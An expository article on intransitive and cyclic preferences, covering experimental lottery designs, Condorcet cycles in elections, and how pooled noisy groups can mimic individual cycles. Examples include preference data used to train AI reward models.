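Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, argued that experimenters had rarely found cycles because they had little theory to tell them which lotteries to use. They took their design from the mathematics of nontransitive dice and built 11 sets of three lotteries. In one set, each lottery had three equally likely payments:

| Lottery | Payments |
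|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

In one set of three lotteries, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. A person who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. One hundred people compared every pair twice. With this set, 59 per cent of them produced a cycle in the first round and 60 per cent in the second, more than twice the usual 25 per cent limit for random error. Rates in the other sets were much lower, mostly between 10 and 35 per cent.

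Birnbaum's *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020) estimated how many of these cycles error could explain. Although his own experiments had found very few cycles, he concluded that many of these cycles were real. In three of the 11 sets, an estimated 34 to 51 per cent of people truly preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. The average across all 11 sets was 18 per cent.

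This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one that inspired the design. In the set above, 26 people showed it in both rounds, and nobody showed the predicted cycle in both. Choosing the option more likely to win therefore doesn't explain the result well, but regret could.

Birnbaum's model fitted that set poorly, which weakens the estimate. The model assumes that true preferences stay the same between rounds, but 33 people showed the common cycle only in the first round, while just 13 showed it only in the second. Between the rounds, participants ranked the three lotteries, which forced them to put the options in a consistent order. The model was a good fit for the other two sets with strong evidence of cycles.

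### Whether preferences switch sharply or gradually

If regret explains those cycles, people can have cyclic preferences without ignoring any differences. Ranyard and colleagues examined whether this is also true of Tversky's gambles. In their threshold model, a person has one strength of preference for small differences and another for large ones, while in their additive difference model the strength changes steadily as the difference grows. Both models allow for random variation and can produce the same cycles.

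The table shows how often one of Tversky's participants chose the higher prize, depending on how many steps apart the gambles were.

| Steps apart | Observed | Threshold model | Additive difference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 74% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 74% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 33% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 33% | 20% |

His preference for the higher prize weakened at every step, and the additive difference model reproduces this decline much better than the threshold model does. Of the six participants with cycles in their majority choices, the additive difference model explained five better. The threshold model was better for the other, the student whose cycle had shares of 65 per cent. For that student, the evidence for the threshold model was also about 11 times as strong as the evidence for a mixture of changing rankings, even though the mixture fitted his choices.

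Ranyard and colleagues then added four replications, for a total of 116 participants. Where they could use a person's other choices to predict a cycle, one of the two models with cyclic preferences fit best in two-thirds of cases. They also report earlier analyses of the replications that found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for more than 20 per cent of participants.

That is several times the rate that Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated, for more than one reason. One of the replications had screened its participants, and all four collected more answers per person, which makes a weak but lasting cycle easier to detect. Birnbaum objects that tests of weak stochastic transitivity can mistake changing rankings for cyclic preferences. Strong evidence shows that some people have lasting cycles among these gambles, but researchers still dispute whether they make up 5 or 20 per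 cent of the population.

### How common such cycles are, and how to recognize them

None of these experiments measured how often threshold rules produce cycles among options that weren't designed to produce them. The earlier preference experiments that Tversky reviewed found no significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity, although he thought weak statistical tests might be part of the reason. Even Tversky's own gambles produced few cycles when people could read the probabilities as numbers. Threshold-driven cycles are therefore probably rare in ordinary sets of options, and attributing a cycle to a threshold requires specific evidence.

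Some of that evidence comes from the options themselves, since a threshold rule produces cycles only when options that are better on one attribute are worse on the other, and neighbouring options differ little on the more important one. Such a rule is most plausible for attributes that people can judge only roughly, such as areas on a chart or unreliable test scores.

The clearest sign of a threshold rule in a person's choices is a reversal at the widest gaps on the main attribute. To test for one, an analyst groups the person's comparisons by the size of the gap, as in the last table, and checks whether the majority choice changes as the gap widens. She must also check each link in the chain separately, because a consistent ranking can produce the same pattern on average. The student with the ranking E, A, B, C, D, for example, takes the higher prize in most neighbouring pairs and prefers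 E to A. If the person reliably prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A, no ranking fits. As with error rates, the choices must all come from one person.

Tversky's method for the applicants also estimates the threshold. For each possible threshold, he counted the choices that went against the main attribute when the gap was at or below the threshold, plus those that followed it when the gap was at or above the threshold. The estimate is the threshold with the highest total, which was 9 percentile points for one student. Because the analyst picks the threshold that best fits the data, she should test it on new choices, as Tversky did two weeks later.

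The estimated threshold also predicts which triples should be intransitive. With five equally spaced options, a person who ignores gaps of up to three steps will have cycles only in ABE, ACE and ADE, the triples that include the two options furthest apart. If the person's accuracy improves as the gap widens, random error will rarely produce cycles in those triples, so repeated cycles there are strong evidence of a threshold or something close to one. A person who ignores only single steps will have cycles in ABC, BCD and CDE. Random error is also most likely to produce cycles in these triples, so the analyst needs many repeated choices to distinguish it from a threshold.

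## How pooling people with coherent preferences produces cycles

Pooled votes can form a cycle even if nobody follows a threshold rule or makes a mistake, as they do for the three people who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785. In larger groups, whether a cycle appears depends on how many people hold each ranking.

### Which mixtures of rankings form a cycle

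The political scientist Nicholas Miller found an exact condition for majorities over three options to form a cycle. *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List 2001) uses this condition to study how likely cycles are. The first step is to pair off people with opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, and remove them. Two such people disagree about every pair of options, so removing both changes no majority. At most three of the six possible rankings then remain. The majorities form a cycle if and only if the remaining rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reversals of those three, and each belongs to fewer than half of the remaining people.

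Suppose 100 people have these rankings:

| Ranking | People | Opposite ranking | People | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 30 | CBA | 10 | 20 |
| BCA | 25 | ACB | 10 | 15 |
| CAB | 20 | BAC | 5 | 15 |

Fifty people are left over, and fewer than half of them hold any one of the three rankings, so there is a cycle. A beats B by 60 votes to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 55 to 45. If another 20 people with the ranking ABC joined, 40 of the 70 people left over would hold that ranking, which is more than half. A would then beat C by 65 to 55, and the cycle would disappear.

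Two groups of unequal size can't produce a cycle, however many options there are, if everyone in a group has the same ranking and nobody makes mistakes. The larger group wins every pair on which the two disagree, and both groups vote the same way on the rest, so the majority preferences match the larger group's ranking. If the groups are equal in size, ties can occur. For example, groups with the rankings ABC and BCA tie on A against B and on A against C, while everyone prefers B to C. This counts as a cycle only under a definition that allows ties.

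A third group can complete a cycle even if it is tiny. Suppose 495 people rank three options ABC, 495 rank them BCA and 10 rank them CAB. B beats C by 990 to 10. The two large groups split evenly on the other pairs, so the group of 10 decides both votes, and A beats B and C beats A by 505 to 495 each.

The majorities in a cycle can also be large. Take ten options arranged in a circle and ten people, each of whom starts their ranking at a different option and continues round the circle. Each option then beats the next by nine votes to one. But the ten options also contain cycles of three, and the triangle inequality limits the three majority shares in each of these to a total of 2, so the smallest is at most two-thirds.

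### How a shared dimension prevents cycles

Suppose people vote on whether a report should have one page (A), five pages (B) or twenty (C). Their ideal lengths differ, but each person likes the report less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Nobody ranks five pages last, because anyone who finds five pages too long likes twenty even less, and anyone who finds five too short likes one even less.

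This rules out a cycle because a cycle in either direction requires someone to rank B last. The cycle A over B, B over C and C over A needs the ranking CAB, and the reverse cycle needs ACB. A cycle is also impossible if there is an option that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks second, because each option takes every position once in the three rankings that form a cycle.

Similar conditions exist for larger sets of options. According to *Map of Elections* (2024), an odd number of voters always produces a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other by a majority, if their preferences are single-peaked, single-crossing or group-separable. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can stand in a line so that, for every pair of options, all supporters of one stand to the left of all supporters of the other. The person in the middle is then on the winning side of every vote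 between two options. Preferences are group-separable if the options can be divided into two blocks so that each voter ranks all of one block, whichever they prefer, above all of the other, and each block can be divided again in the same way. With an even number of voters, there may be no option that beats all the others, only one that beats some and ties with the rest.

Everyone has to judge on the same dimension. If some people judge the report by its length and others by its tone, the group can have a cycle even if each person has an ideal point on their own scale. If everyone cares about both, a Condorcet winner is certain only when the voters' ideal points are arranged symmetrically, which is very unlikely in a large population.

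Even with one dimension, a large population will contain a few people who prefer both one page and twenty pages to five. These exceptions usually don't cause a cycle. *Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) describes simulations by Niemi in which the majority preferences were more likely to form a ranking as the share of voters with single-peaked preferences increased. A few exceptions could still matter, as in the example of 495, 495 and 10 people, but the 10 people can complete that cycle only if the other two groups differ in size by fewer than 10.

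### How noise lets two groups form a cycle

The result for two groups no longer holds if people sometimes vote against their own ranking. Suppose 60 per cent of a population mildly prefers Z to Y and Y to X, with a gap of 1.2 between neighbouring Bradley-Terry scores. The other 40 per cent strongly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, with gaps of 5. The table shows how they vote.

| Comparison | Mild group (60%) | Strong group (40%) | Everyone |
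|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 23.1% | 99.3% | 53.6% |
| Y over Z | 23.1% | 99.3% | 53.6% |
| Z over X | 91.7% | under 0.01% | 55.0% |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, although each person has one true ranking and the population contains only two different true rankings.

Members of the larger, mild group vote against their own ranking almost a quarter of the time when comparing neighbouring options, so the smaller, strong group wins both of those comparisons. Between Z and X, the mild group's score gap is twice as large, and its members vote against their ranking only 8 per cent of the time. The strong group can't make up for this because its members already vote almost unanimously on neighbouring options, so the mild group wins.

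This doesn't contradict Miller's condition, because a noisy group votes like a population with many rankings. We can model each person as drawing a complete ranking at random. They pick a first choice with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the option's score, and then a second choice from the remaining options in the same way. This gives exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities on each pair. The two groups together would draw all six rankings. After opposite rankings cancel, XYZ is left with 7.2 per cent of the population, and YZX and ZXY with 8.6 per cent each. These three rankings form a cycle, and none has half of what remains.

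Noise produces the cycle only if one group is less firm than the other and errs less often as the score gap widens. If both groups had the same score gaps, the larger one would win every pair. If the mild group erred 23 per cent of the time on all three pairs and the strong group never erred, the smaller group would win every pair.

With these scores, the majorities form a cycle only when the strong group makes up between about 35 and 45 per cent of the population. If the group is smaller, the majorities give the ranking ZYX, and if it is larger, XYZ. The cycle is also easy to miss in a small data set, since it takes about 760 votes on a pair for a majority of 53.6 per cent to be two standard deviations from a tie.

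### Cycle rates if every ranking is equally likely

Researchers often estimate how common cycles should be by assuming that each person is equally likely to have any possible ranking, an assumption called the impartial culture. With three options and three people, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. The rate is 6.9 per cent for five people and approaches 8.8 per cent as the group grows.

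That is much lower than the 25 per cent that coin tosses produce, because each person's answers have to fit a ranking. Since any ranking agrees with only one or two of the statements A over B, B over C and C over A, someone who accepts one of them is less likely to accept another. If all rankings are equally likely, the correlation between any two of the answers is −1/3. In a large group the three vote margins follow a normal distribution with the same correlation, and the chance that all three point the same way round the cycle is

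$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 0.088$$

These rates apply when the same people vote on every pair. If each vote comes from a different, randomly chosen person, nothing ties the three answers together, and the rate for this population rises to the coin-toss figure of 25 per cent. (For other mixtures of rankings, single votes can form cycles up to a third of the time.)

More options make cycles more common. The next table gives the chance that 25 people with random rankings have no Condorcet winner.

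| Options | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |

The chance of a cycle somewhere among the options is even higher, because when one option beats all the others, some of those others may still form a cycle.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with at least three people, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as options are added. They studied people comparing a language model's responses, and concluded that a reward model, which gives each response one score, can't fully represent human preferences. Their proof holds when all rankings are equally likely. It also holds under the Luce model, in which people draw rankings by the method described above for the two noisy groups, provided the scores stay within fixed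 limits.

But if everyone draws from the same Luce model, the majorities in the whole population fit a ranking, because the chance of preferring one response to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula. The cycles come from asking only a few people about a large number of responses, many of which must be nearly equal in value. Asking more people would remove any particular cycle, unless some of the responses were exactly tied. The theorem explains why the majorities in small panels fit no ranking, but it doesn't show that the whole population has cyclic preferences.

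### Why equally likely rankings are unrealistic

If every ranking is equally likely, no option is more popular than any other, and a person's opinion of one pair doesn't help predict which similar options they might like. Every pairwise vote in the full population would be an exact tie, so the winner of each vote in a sample depends entirely on who happens to be in it.

Small departures from this assumption have large effects. Suppose 20 per cent of the population has the ranking ABC and 16 per cent has each of the other five. Majorities of 52 per cent then prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. A sample of 101 people would often reverse one of these majorities, but a sample of 10,000 would almost never do so. List shows that as the group grows, even a slight departure typically moves the chance of a cycle towards zero, or towards certainty if the departure favours three rankings that together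 form a cycle.

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that with three options and very large samples, cycles are most likely when all rankings are equally likely, unless the population's own majorities already form a cycle. They expect the same to be true for more options but have not proved it. The 8.8 per cent figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a prediction.

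The result does not extend to small samples. Suppose slightly more than half of a population ranks the options ABC and the rest is split evenly between BCA and CAB. The population's majority preferences follow the ranking ABC, but the majority preferences of a random panel of five people would form a cycle about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent if all rankings were equally likely.

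### How often cycles occur in elections and surveys

Ranked ballots show how each voter would vote on every pair of candidates, so researchers can check real elections for cycles. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked three sets of public elections and a large set of internet polls while testing a new way to rank candidates. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking, allowing ties.

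| Data | Number | Average voters or respondents | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public elections | 538 | 70,794 | 0.4% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 5,125 | 1.3% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 48,475 | 0% |
| National election surveys | 253 | about 1,730 | 0.4% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 33, in polls with a winner | 26% |

The Scottish elections had seven candidates on average. If all rankings were equally likely, more than a third of elections with seven candidates would have no Condorcet winner. The actual share in the Scottish elections was 1.3 per cent.

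Barbaro and Kurella also looked for cycles below the winner. Only five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates in their surveys formed a cycle, or 0.06 per cent. If all rankings without ties had been equally likely, about 700 would have. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election had no winner. When they repeatedly drew new samples from the Peruvian respondents, 74 per cent of the samples had no cycle, and the cycle also disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for groups of voters that the survey had missed.

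Earlier estimates were much higher. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey of the literature counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle.

The two American elections in which no candidate beat every other head to head were both close. In a Minneapolis council race in 2021, with about 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, there would have been no cycle. In an Oakland school board race in 2022, the margins were 557, 299 and 46. Different rules for choosing a winner from such a cycle can pick different candidates, as they did in Minneapolis.

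Internet polls differ because they usually have few voters and many options. Those with a Condorcet winner had nine options on average. Some polls have no Condorcet winner because of ties, since an even number of voters can divide equally. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found cycles in 17 per cent of an earlier set of polls with at least 10 votes, but in 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100 and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. Most cycles in small polls therefore seem to result from having few voters rather than from lasting divisions of opinion.

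The rate of cycles also depends on what is being ranked, so a low rate in national elections doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wide range of rankings, including results from sports such as Formula 1 and the Tour de France. In 86 per cent of cases one option beats all the others, and in another 8 per cent the best option ties with some of the others but loses to none. In the remaining 6 per cent every option loses to another, which is possible only if there is a cycle. Among rankings of cities, every option loses to another in 35 per cent of cases.

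### Why cycles are rare in national elections

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles mainly to the left-right scale. Voters tend to give a party lower ratings the further it is from their own position, and this distance accounts for about half of the variation in ratings. A party that lies between two others is therefore less likely than the other two to be ranked last. However, preferences are only roughly single-peaked. Almost every possible ranking occurs in a large survey, and in most of the elections people's ratings varied along two or three dimensions, so the theorem about a single shared dimension doesn't rule out cycles.

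The Dutch election of 2017 shows why even narrow majorities rarely turn into a cycle. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. One way to create a cycle would be to reverse the first two results and keep the third. Voters who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last would help reverse both, but only 50 respondents had this ranking, which places the centrist party below both outer ones. Most other changes in the sample would help reverse one result but either leave the other unchanged or make it harder to reverse.

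### Whether a low cycle rate rules out factions

Panels that judge the output of AI systems are much smaller than electorates. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare images from four image-generating models. Two panels of five designers judged the images on nine criteria between them, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. For every prompt, Zhu and colleagues checked whether the panel's majorities formed a cycle among any three of the four images. They did the same with samples of five people and four options from three other data sets.

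| Data | Prompts or samples with a cycle |
|---|---|
| TASTE, across the nine criteria | 6% to 15% |
| Sushi preferences | 10.7% |
| MovieLens film ratings | 14.6% |
| HPSv2, AI-generated images | 6.0% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

The 21.1 per cent baseline counts any cycle among the four options. With random rankings, only about 14 per cent of panels would have no Condorcet winner, so these rates are not directly comparable with the election figures.

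Zhu and colleagues asked whether the designers shared a weak common taste or belonged to factions, groups with consistent but incompatible tastes. They assumed that factions would push the cycle rate above that of random rankings, while a shared taste with individual noise would push it below. Since no criterion had a rate above 21.1 per cent, they concluded that there were no factions and therefore recommended training one shared model of the designers' preferences.

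The designers' rankings were clearly not random. Only four of the nine criteria had a rate significantly below the baseline, but together the nine rates amount to 84 cycles in 720 prompts, while random rankings would have produced about 152. The weak step is assuming that a low rate rules out factions. Suppose three designers on a panel always prefer plain layouts, the other two always prefer ornate ones, and nobody makes mistakes. The three win every vote on which the factions disagree, so the panel never has a cycle. Its rate of zero would be even further below the baseline than any in TASTE, and the test would wrongly indicate that the panel had no factions.

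Adding noise can raise the cycle rate from below the random level to above it. If three designers voted like the mild group described earlier and two like the strong group, and each ranked three images once, the panel would have a cycle about 14 per cent of the time, twice the 6.9 per cent that random rankings produce with three options and five people. Two factions can therefore have a cycle rate well below or well above the random level, depending on how firm their members' preferences are. Three factions with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB can also raise the rate. A low rate is therefore not evidence against factions, though a high rate may be a sign of them.

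MovieLens recommends films to its users by finding others with similar tastes, which works only if tastes differ in consistent ways. But the cycle rate in its ratings is also below 21.1 per cent, so the same reasoning would imply that film viewers have no factions either.

Other results from TASTE do rule out some kinds of division. A panel split three to two between opposite rankings, with no errors, would have produced only three-to-two votes, but 53 per cent of the votes were unanimous or four to one. Factions that agreed about some images and disagreed about others could still produce such votes, especially if their members sometimes made mistakes. On the panel that judged aesthetics, one designer belonged to the pair that disagreed most on all five criteria. Zhu and colleagues treat this person as a rater with low agreement, but a designer with a consistent minority taste would look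 the same in their averages.

The cycle rates also don't show whether individual designers had cyclic preferences. Each designer chose between pairs of images, but Zhu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each designer's six choices for a prompt and used the resulting ranking in their analysis. This step would have removed any cycle in a designer's own choices.

The released data, which cover 3,600 sets of six comparisons, reportedly contain no intransitive triples. That would be surprising if the designers had made all six choices independently. Even a judge who was right 99 per cent of the time on every pair would be expected to produce a cycle in about 100 of the sets. The designers may have adjusted their answers to be consistent, or the collection process may have removed the cycles. Either way, the data can't show how often a designer's first answers formed a cycle.

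## What data are needed to tell the sources apart

A majority table records how many people chose each option, but not who they were. Without that information, even an unlimited number of votes may not show whether a cycle comes from one person's way of comparing options or from a population of coherent people, because both can produce the same table.

### Why one person and a population can produce the same table

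Suppose a population consists of several groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, write the share of votes for option $i$ over option $j$ as a weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_h w_h \, \sigma\big(s_i^{(h)} - s_j^{(h)}\big), \qquad \sigma(\delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta}}$$

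Here $w_h$ is group $h$'s share of the population and $s_i^{(h)}$ is the score that group gives option $i$. The majority margin is the share for $i$ minus the share for $j$, or $2P(i \text{ over } j) - 1$. Since $2\sigma(\delta) - 1$ equals $\tanh(\delta/2)$, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, the margin is

$$M(i, j) = \sum_h w_h \tanh\!\left(\frac{s_i^{(h)} - s_j^{(h)}}{2}\right)$$

A majority prefers $i$ to $j$ if this sum is positive. The formula is an additive difference model with groups in place of attributes. Each group's score difference $\delta$ passes through the function $\phi_h(\delta) = w_h \tanh(\delta/2)$, which is continuous, increases with $\delta$ and satisfies $\phi_h(-\delta) = -\phi_h(\delta)$, as Tversky's model requires.

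The population in which 60 per cent mildly prefer Z to Y and Y to X, and 40 per cent strongly prefer X to Y and Y to Z, can be compared with one person choosing between flats called X, Y and Z. On price, she rates X at 0, Y at 1.2 and Z at 2.4. On comfort, she rates X at 10, Y at 5 and Z at 0. To compare two flats, she transforms the difference between their ratings on each attribute with the formula above, then adds the results using weights of 0.6 for price and 0.4 for comfort. Her chance of choosing the first flat over the second is one half plus half that sum.

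| Comparison | Mild group, or price | Strong group, or comfort | Sum | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | −0.322 | +0.395 | +0.072 | 53.6% |
| Y over Z | −0.322 | +0.395 | +0.072 | 53.6% |
| Z over X | +0.500 | −0.400 | +0.100 | 55.0% |

The population and the person produce the same cycle with the same shares, so no analysis of the vote totals can tell them apart.

Tversky's theorem about attributes therefore also applies to groups. Two groups of equal size have the same difference function, so majorities across both groups always rank the options by the groups' combined scores. If scores can take any value, two groups of unequal size, or three or more groups of any size, will produce a cycle for some set of options, because $\tanh$ is not linear.

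### Tables that no mixture of rankings can produce

Some people who compare attributes produce tables that no population of coherent people could. A group's difference function always flattens out, because no more than 100% of its members can vote for an option, while a person may give large gaps more and more weight.

Every ranking agrees with one or two of the statements A over B, B over C and C over A, because agreeing with all or none of them would mean a cycle. The share of votes for A over B is the share of people whose ranking puts A above B, and the same holds for the other pairs. Adding the three shares counts each person once for every statement their ranking agrees with, so the total must lie between 1 and 2:

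$$1 \le P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2$$

The upper limit is the triangle inequality, and the lower limit is the same rule applied to the reverse cycle. The name comes from rewriting the lower limit as $P(A \text{ over } C) \le P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C)$, which resembles the rule that one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two combined.

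A voter with a coherent ranking holds at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three shares can add up to at most 2 in any mixture of rankings. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 add up to 2.4, so no such mixture can produce them. If everyone answers without error, at least 40 per cent of these voters must hold all three preferences and so have cyclic preferences themselves.

The limit also applies to groups of noisy Bradley-Terry judges, since they vote like a population with many rankings. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with showing in 1960 that judges in every random utility model also vote this way. In these models, each option's value varies and the judge picks the option with the higher value.

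The triangle inequality is a different test from weak stochastic transitivity, and *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that passing one does not guarantee passing the other. All four combinations are possible:

| A over B, B over C, C over A | Sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 1.9 | passes | possible |
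| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | fails | possible |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 2.2 | passes | impossible |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | fails | impossible |

The third row could come from a noisy judge with the ranking ABC who finds A and C hard to compare. A violation of the triangle inequality therefore rules out a mixture of rankings, but not always random error. Kalenscher and colleagues' brain-imaging study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, used an index of intransitivity not based on any model of choice. In a commentary on that study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) used both tests to reclassify its participants.

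With up to five options, shares that satisfy the inequality for every triple always fit some mixture of rankings, but with more options they must meet further conditions. Shares can also break the inequality by chance. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, each participant chose 15 times between every pair of five items. With 15 independent votes per pair, the sum has to reach about 2.35 for the violation to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Someone who chose in the direction of the cycle 12 times out of 15 on each of its three pairs would have a sum of 2.4, just above that threshold.

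The three shares must also come from the same population. If one town votes on A and B, a second on B and C, and a third on C and A, the shares could add up to 3 even if every voter has coherent preferences.

We can learn little about individuals from a table that satisfies the inequality, because opposite cycles cancel out. If one person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and another has the reverse cycle, their pooled votes tie on every pair. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they asked language models which of two moral violations was worse. None of the 12 sets of answers from Google's Gemini fitted a mixture of rankings, but the average of the 12 did.

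### What an even split can mean

Vote totals are ambiguous even for a single pair. In the theorem that Saravanan and colleagues proved about anonymous votes, a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1. Three quantities describe the voters:

- The lean, $\mu$, is the average vote.
- The stable component, $\tau$, is the variance between people in their own average votes. It is zero if everyone has the same chance of choosing A.
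- The tie share, $\alpha$, is the share of answers in which the person has no preference and picks an option at random because the question demands a choice.

The votes reveal $\mu$. They are compatible with every combination of the other two that satisfies

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

If the votes split 50:50, $\mu$ is zero, and all three of these populations fit equally well:

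| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference wavers, favouring A half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 |

A clear majority also leaves it uncertain how many voters have a real preference. If A wins 70 per cent of the votes, as many as 60 per cent of the voters may have no preference. Half of them would pick A by chance, and the remaining 40 per cent of voters would all prefer it. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of 70 per cent more precise but would not narrow down the possible explanations.

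The theorem assumes that people without a preference choose each option equally often. If they tend to pick whichever option comes first, we cannot even tell from the votes which option more people prefer.

### Measuring the stable component with repeated votes

Asking the same people twice reveals the stable component. Suppose a person chooses A with probability $p$, which varies between people and averages $\bar p$. Two answers from the same person differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and answers from two randomly chosen people differ with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Averaged over the population, the second figure exceeds the first by twice the variance of $p$. Because a person's average vote is $2p - 1$, its variance $\tau$ is four times the variance of $p$. Therefore

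$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{between}}$ is the rate at which different people disagree and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the rate at which people disagree with themselves.

Suppose two people disagree about a pair 45 per cent of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 15 per cent of the time. The gap is 0.30, so $\tau$ is 0.60. Disagreement of 45 per cent between people implies a vote of about 66 to 34, which allows a $\tau$ of at most 0.90. Two-thirds of the disagreement is therefore stable. In one population that fits these figures, 69 per cent of people prefer A, 31 per cent prefer B, and everyone errs about 8 per cent of the time. Without the repeated votes, the data would only limit $\tau$ to between 0 and 0.90.

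If each disagreement rate comes from 200 independent pairs of answers, the margin of error on 0.60 is about 0.17 either way. Reaching that precision separately for every pair of options would require many answers. But the formula also holds for averages, so an analyst can spread the repeats over many pairs of options and estimate the average stable component.

Repeated votes do not reveal hidden ties, because people who have no preference but must choose will often reverse their answers, and the formula counts these reversals as noise. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people answer "no preference" measures the share of ties directly. It takes two buttons, however, to distinguish people who find the options equally good from people who find them impossible to compare.

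A large stable component may mean that people understood the instructions differently rather than that they want different things. Lasting cycles can occur even when the stable component is zero. If everyone follows the same threshold rule and makes errors equally often, people disagree with each other no more than with their own repeated choices, yet the majority choices form a cycle.

### How memory distorts the estimate

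The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know her chance of choosing each option. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, $D_{\text{within}}$ is too low and the estimate of the stable component is too high. Suppose everyone decides by coin toss, but people remember and repeat half of their answers. Two people's answers then differ 50 per cent of the time, while the same person's two answers differ only 25 per cent of the time, so the formula gives a stable component of 0.50 when the true value is zero.

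In the example with rates of 45 and 15 per cent, suppose people repeated a third of their answers from memory. Without memory, they would have disagreed with themselves 22.5 per cent of the time, and $\tau$ would be 0.45 instead of 0.60.

A longer gap between the two answers reduces the effect of memory but gives preferences more time to change. If they change, $D_{\text{within}}$ rises and the stable component looks smaller. Repeating some pairs within a session and others on a later day indicates roughly how much the delay matters.

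### When each person votes only once

Many data sets contain only one vote from each person. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that a learner can't in general recover hidden groups from such data, even with infinitely many people. Its counterexample has two groups of equal size with exactly opposite preferences. Votes on every pair then split 50:50 however strong those preferences are, just as they would if nobody had a preference.

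A choice among three options can reveal the groups. Suppose half the population gives A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half gives them −2, 0 and 2. The table shows how people vote if their chance of choosing each option is proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is the score they give it. This rule extends the Bradley-Terry model to three options.

| Population | A over B, B over C, A over C | Favourite of the three |
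|---|---|---|
| Two opposite groups | 50% each | A 44%, B 12%, C 44% |
| Everyone indifferent | 50% each | 33% each |

Both groups rank B in the middle, so it is rarely anyone's favourite, but pairwise votes don't show this. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Fox and others to show that, under certain conditions, one choice among three options from each person is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The main conditions are that a person's score for an option is a weighted sum of its known features, that the features vary enough, and that the options shown to people don't depend on their tastes.

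They tested this with simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice, and the learner tried to discover the types and train a language model for each. The models' accuracy on new choices was:

| Type | Choices between two | Choices among three | Types known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of the opposites | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Second of the opposites | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
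| Third type | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options improved accuracy for the two opposite types, but it remained far below what the learner could achieve when it was given each person's type. A practical method may not be able to use all the information in the data, even when that information is sufficient in principle.

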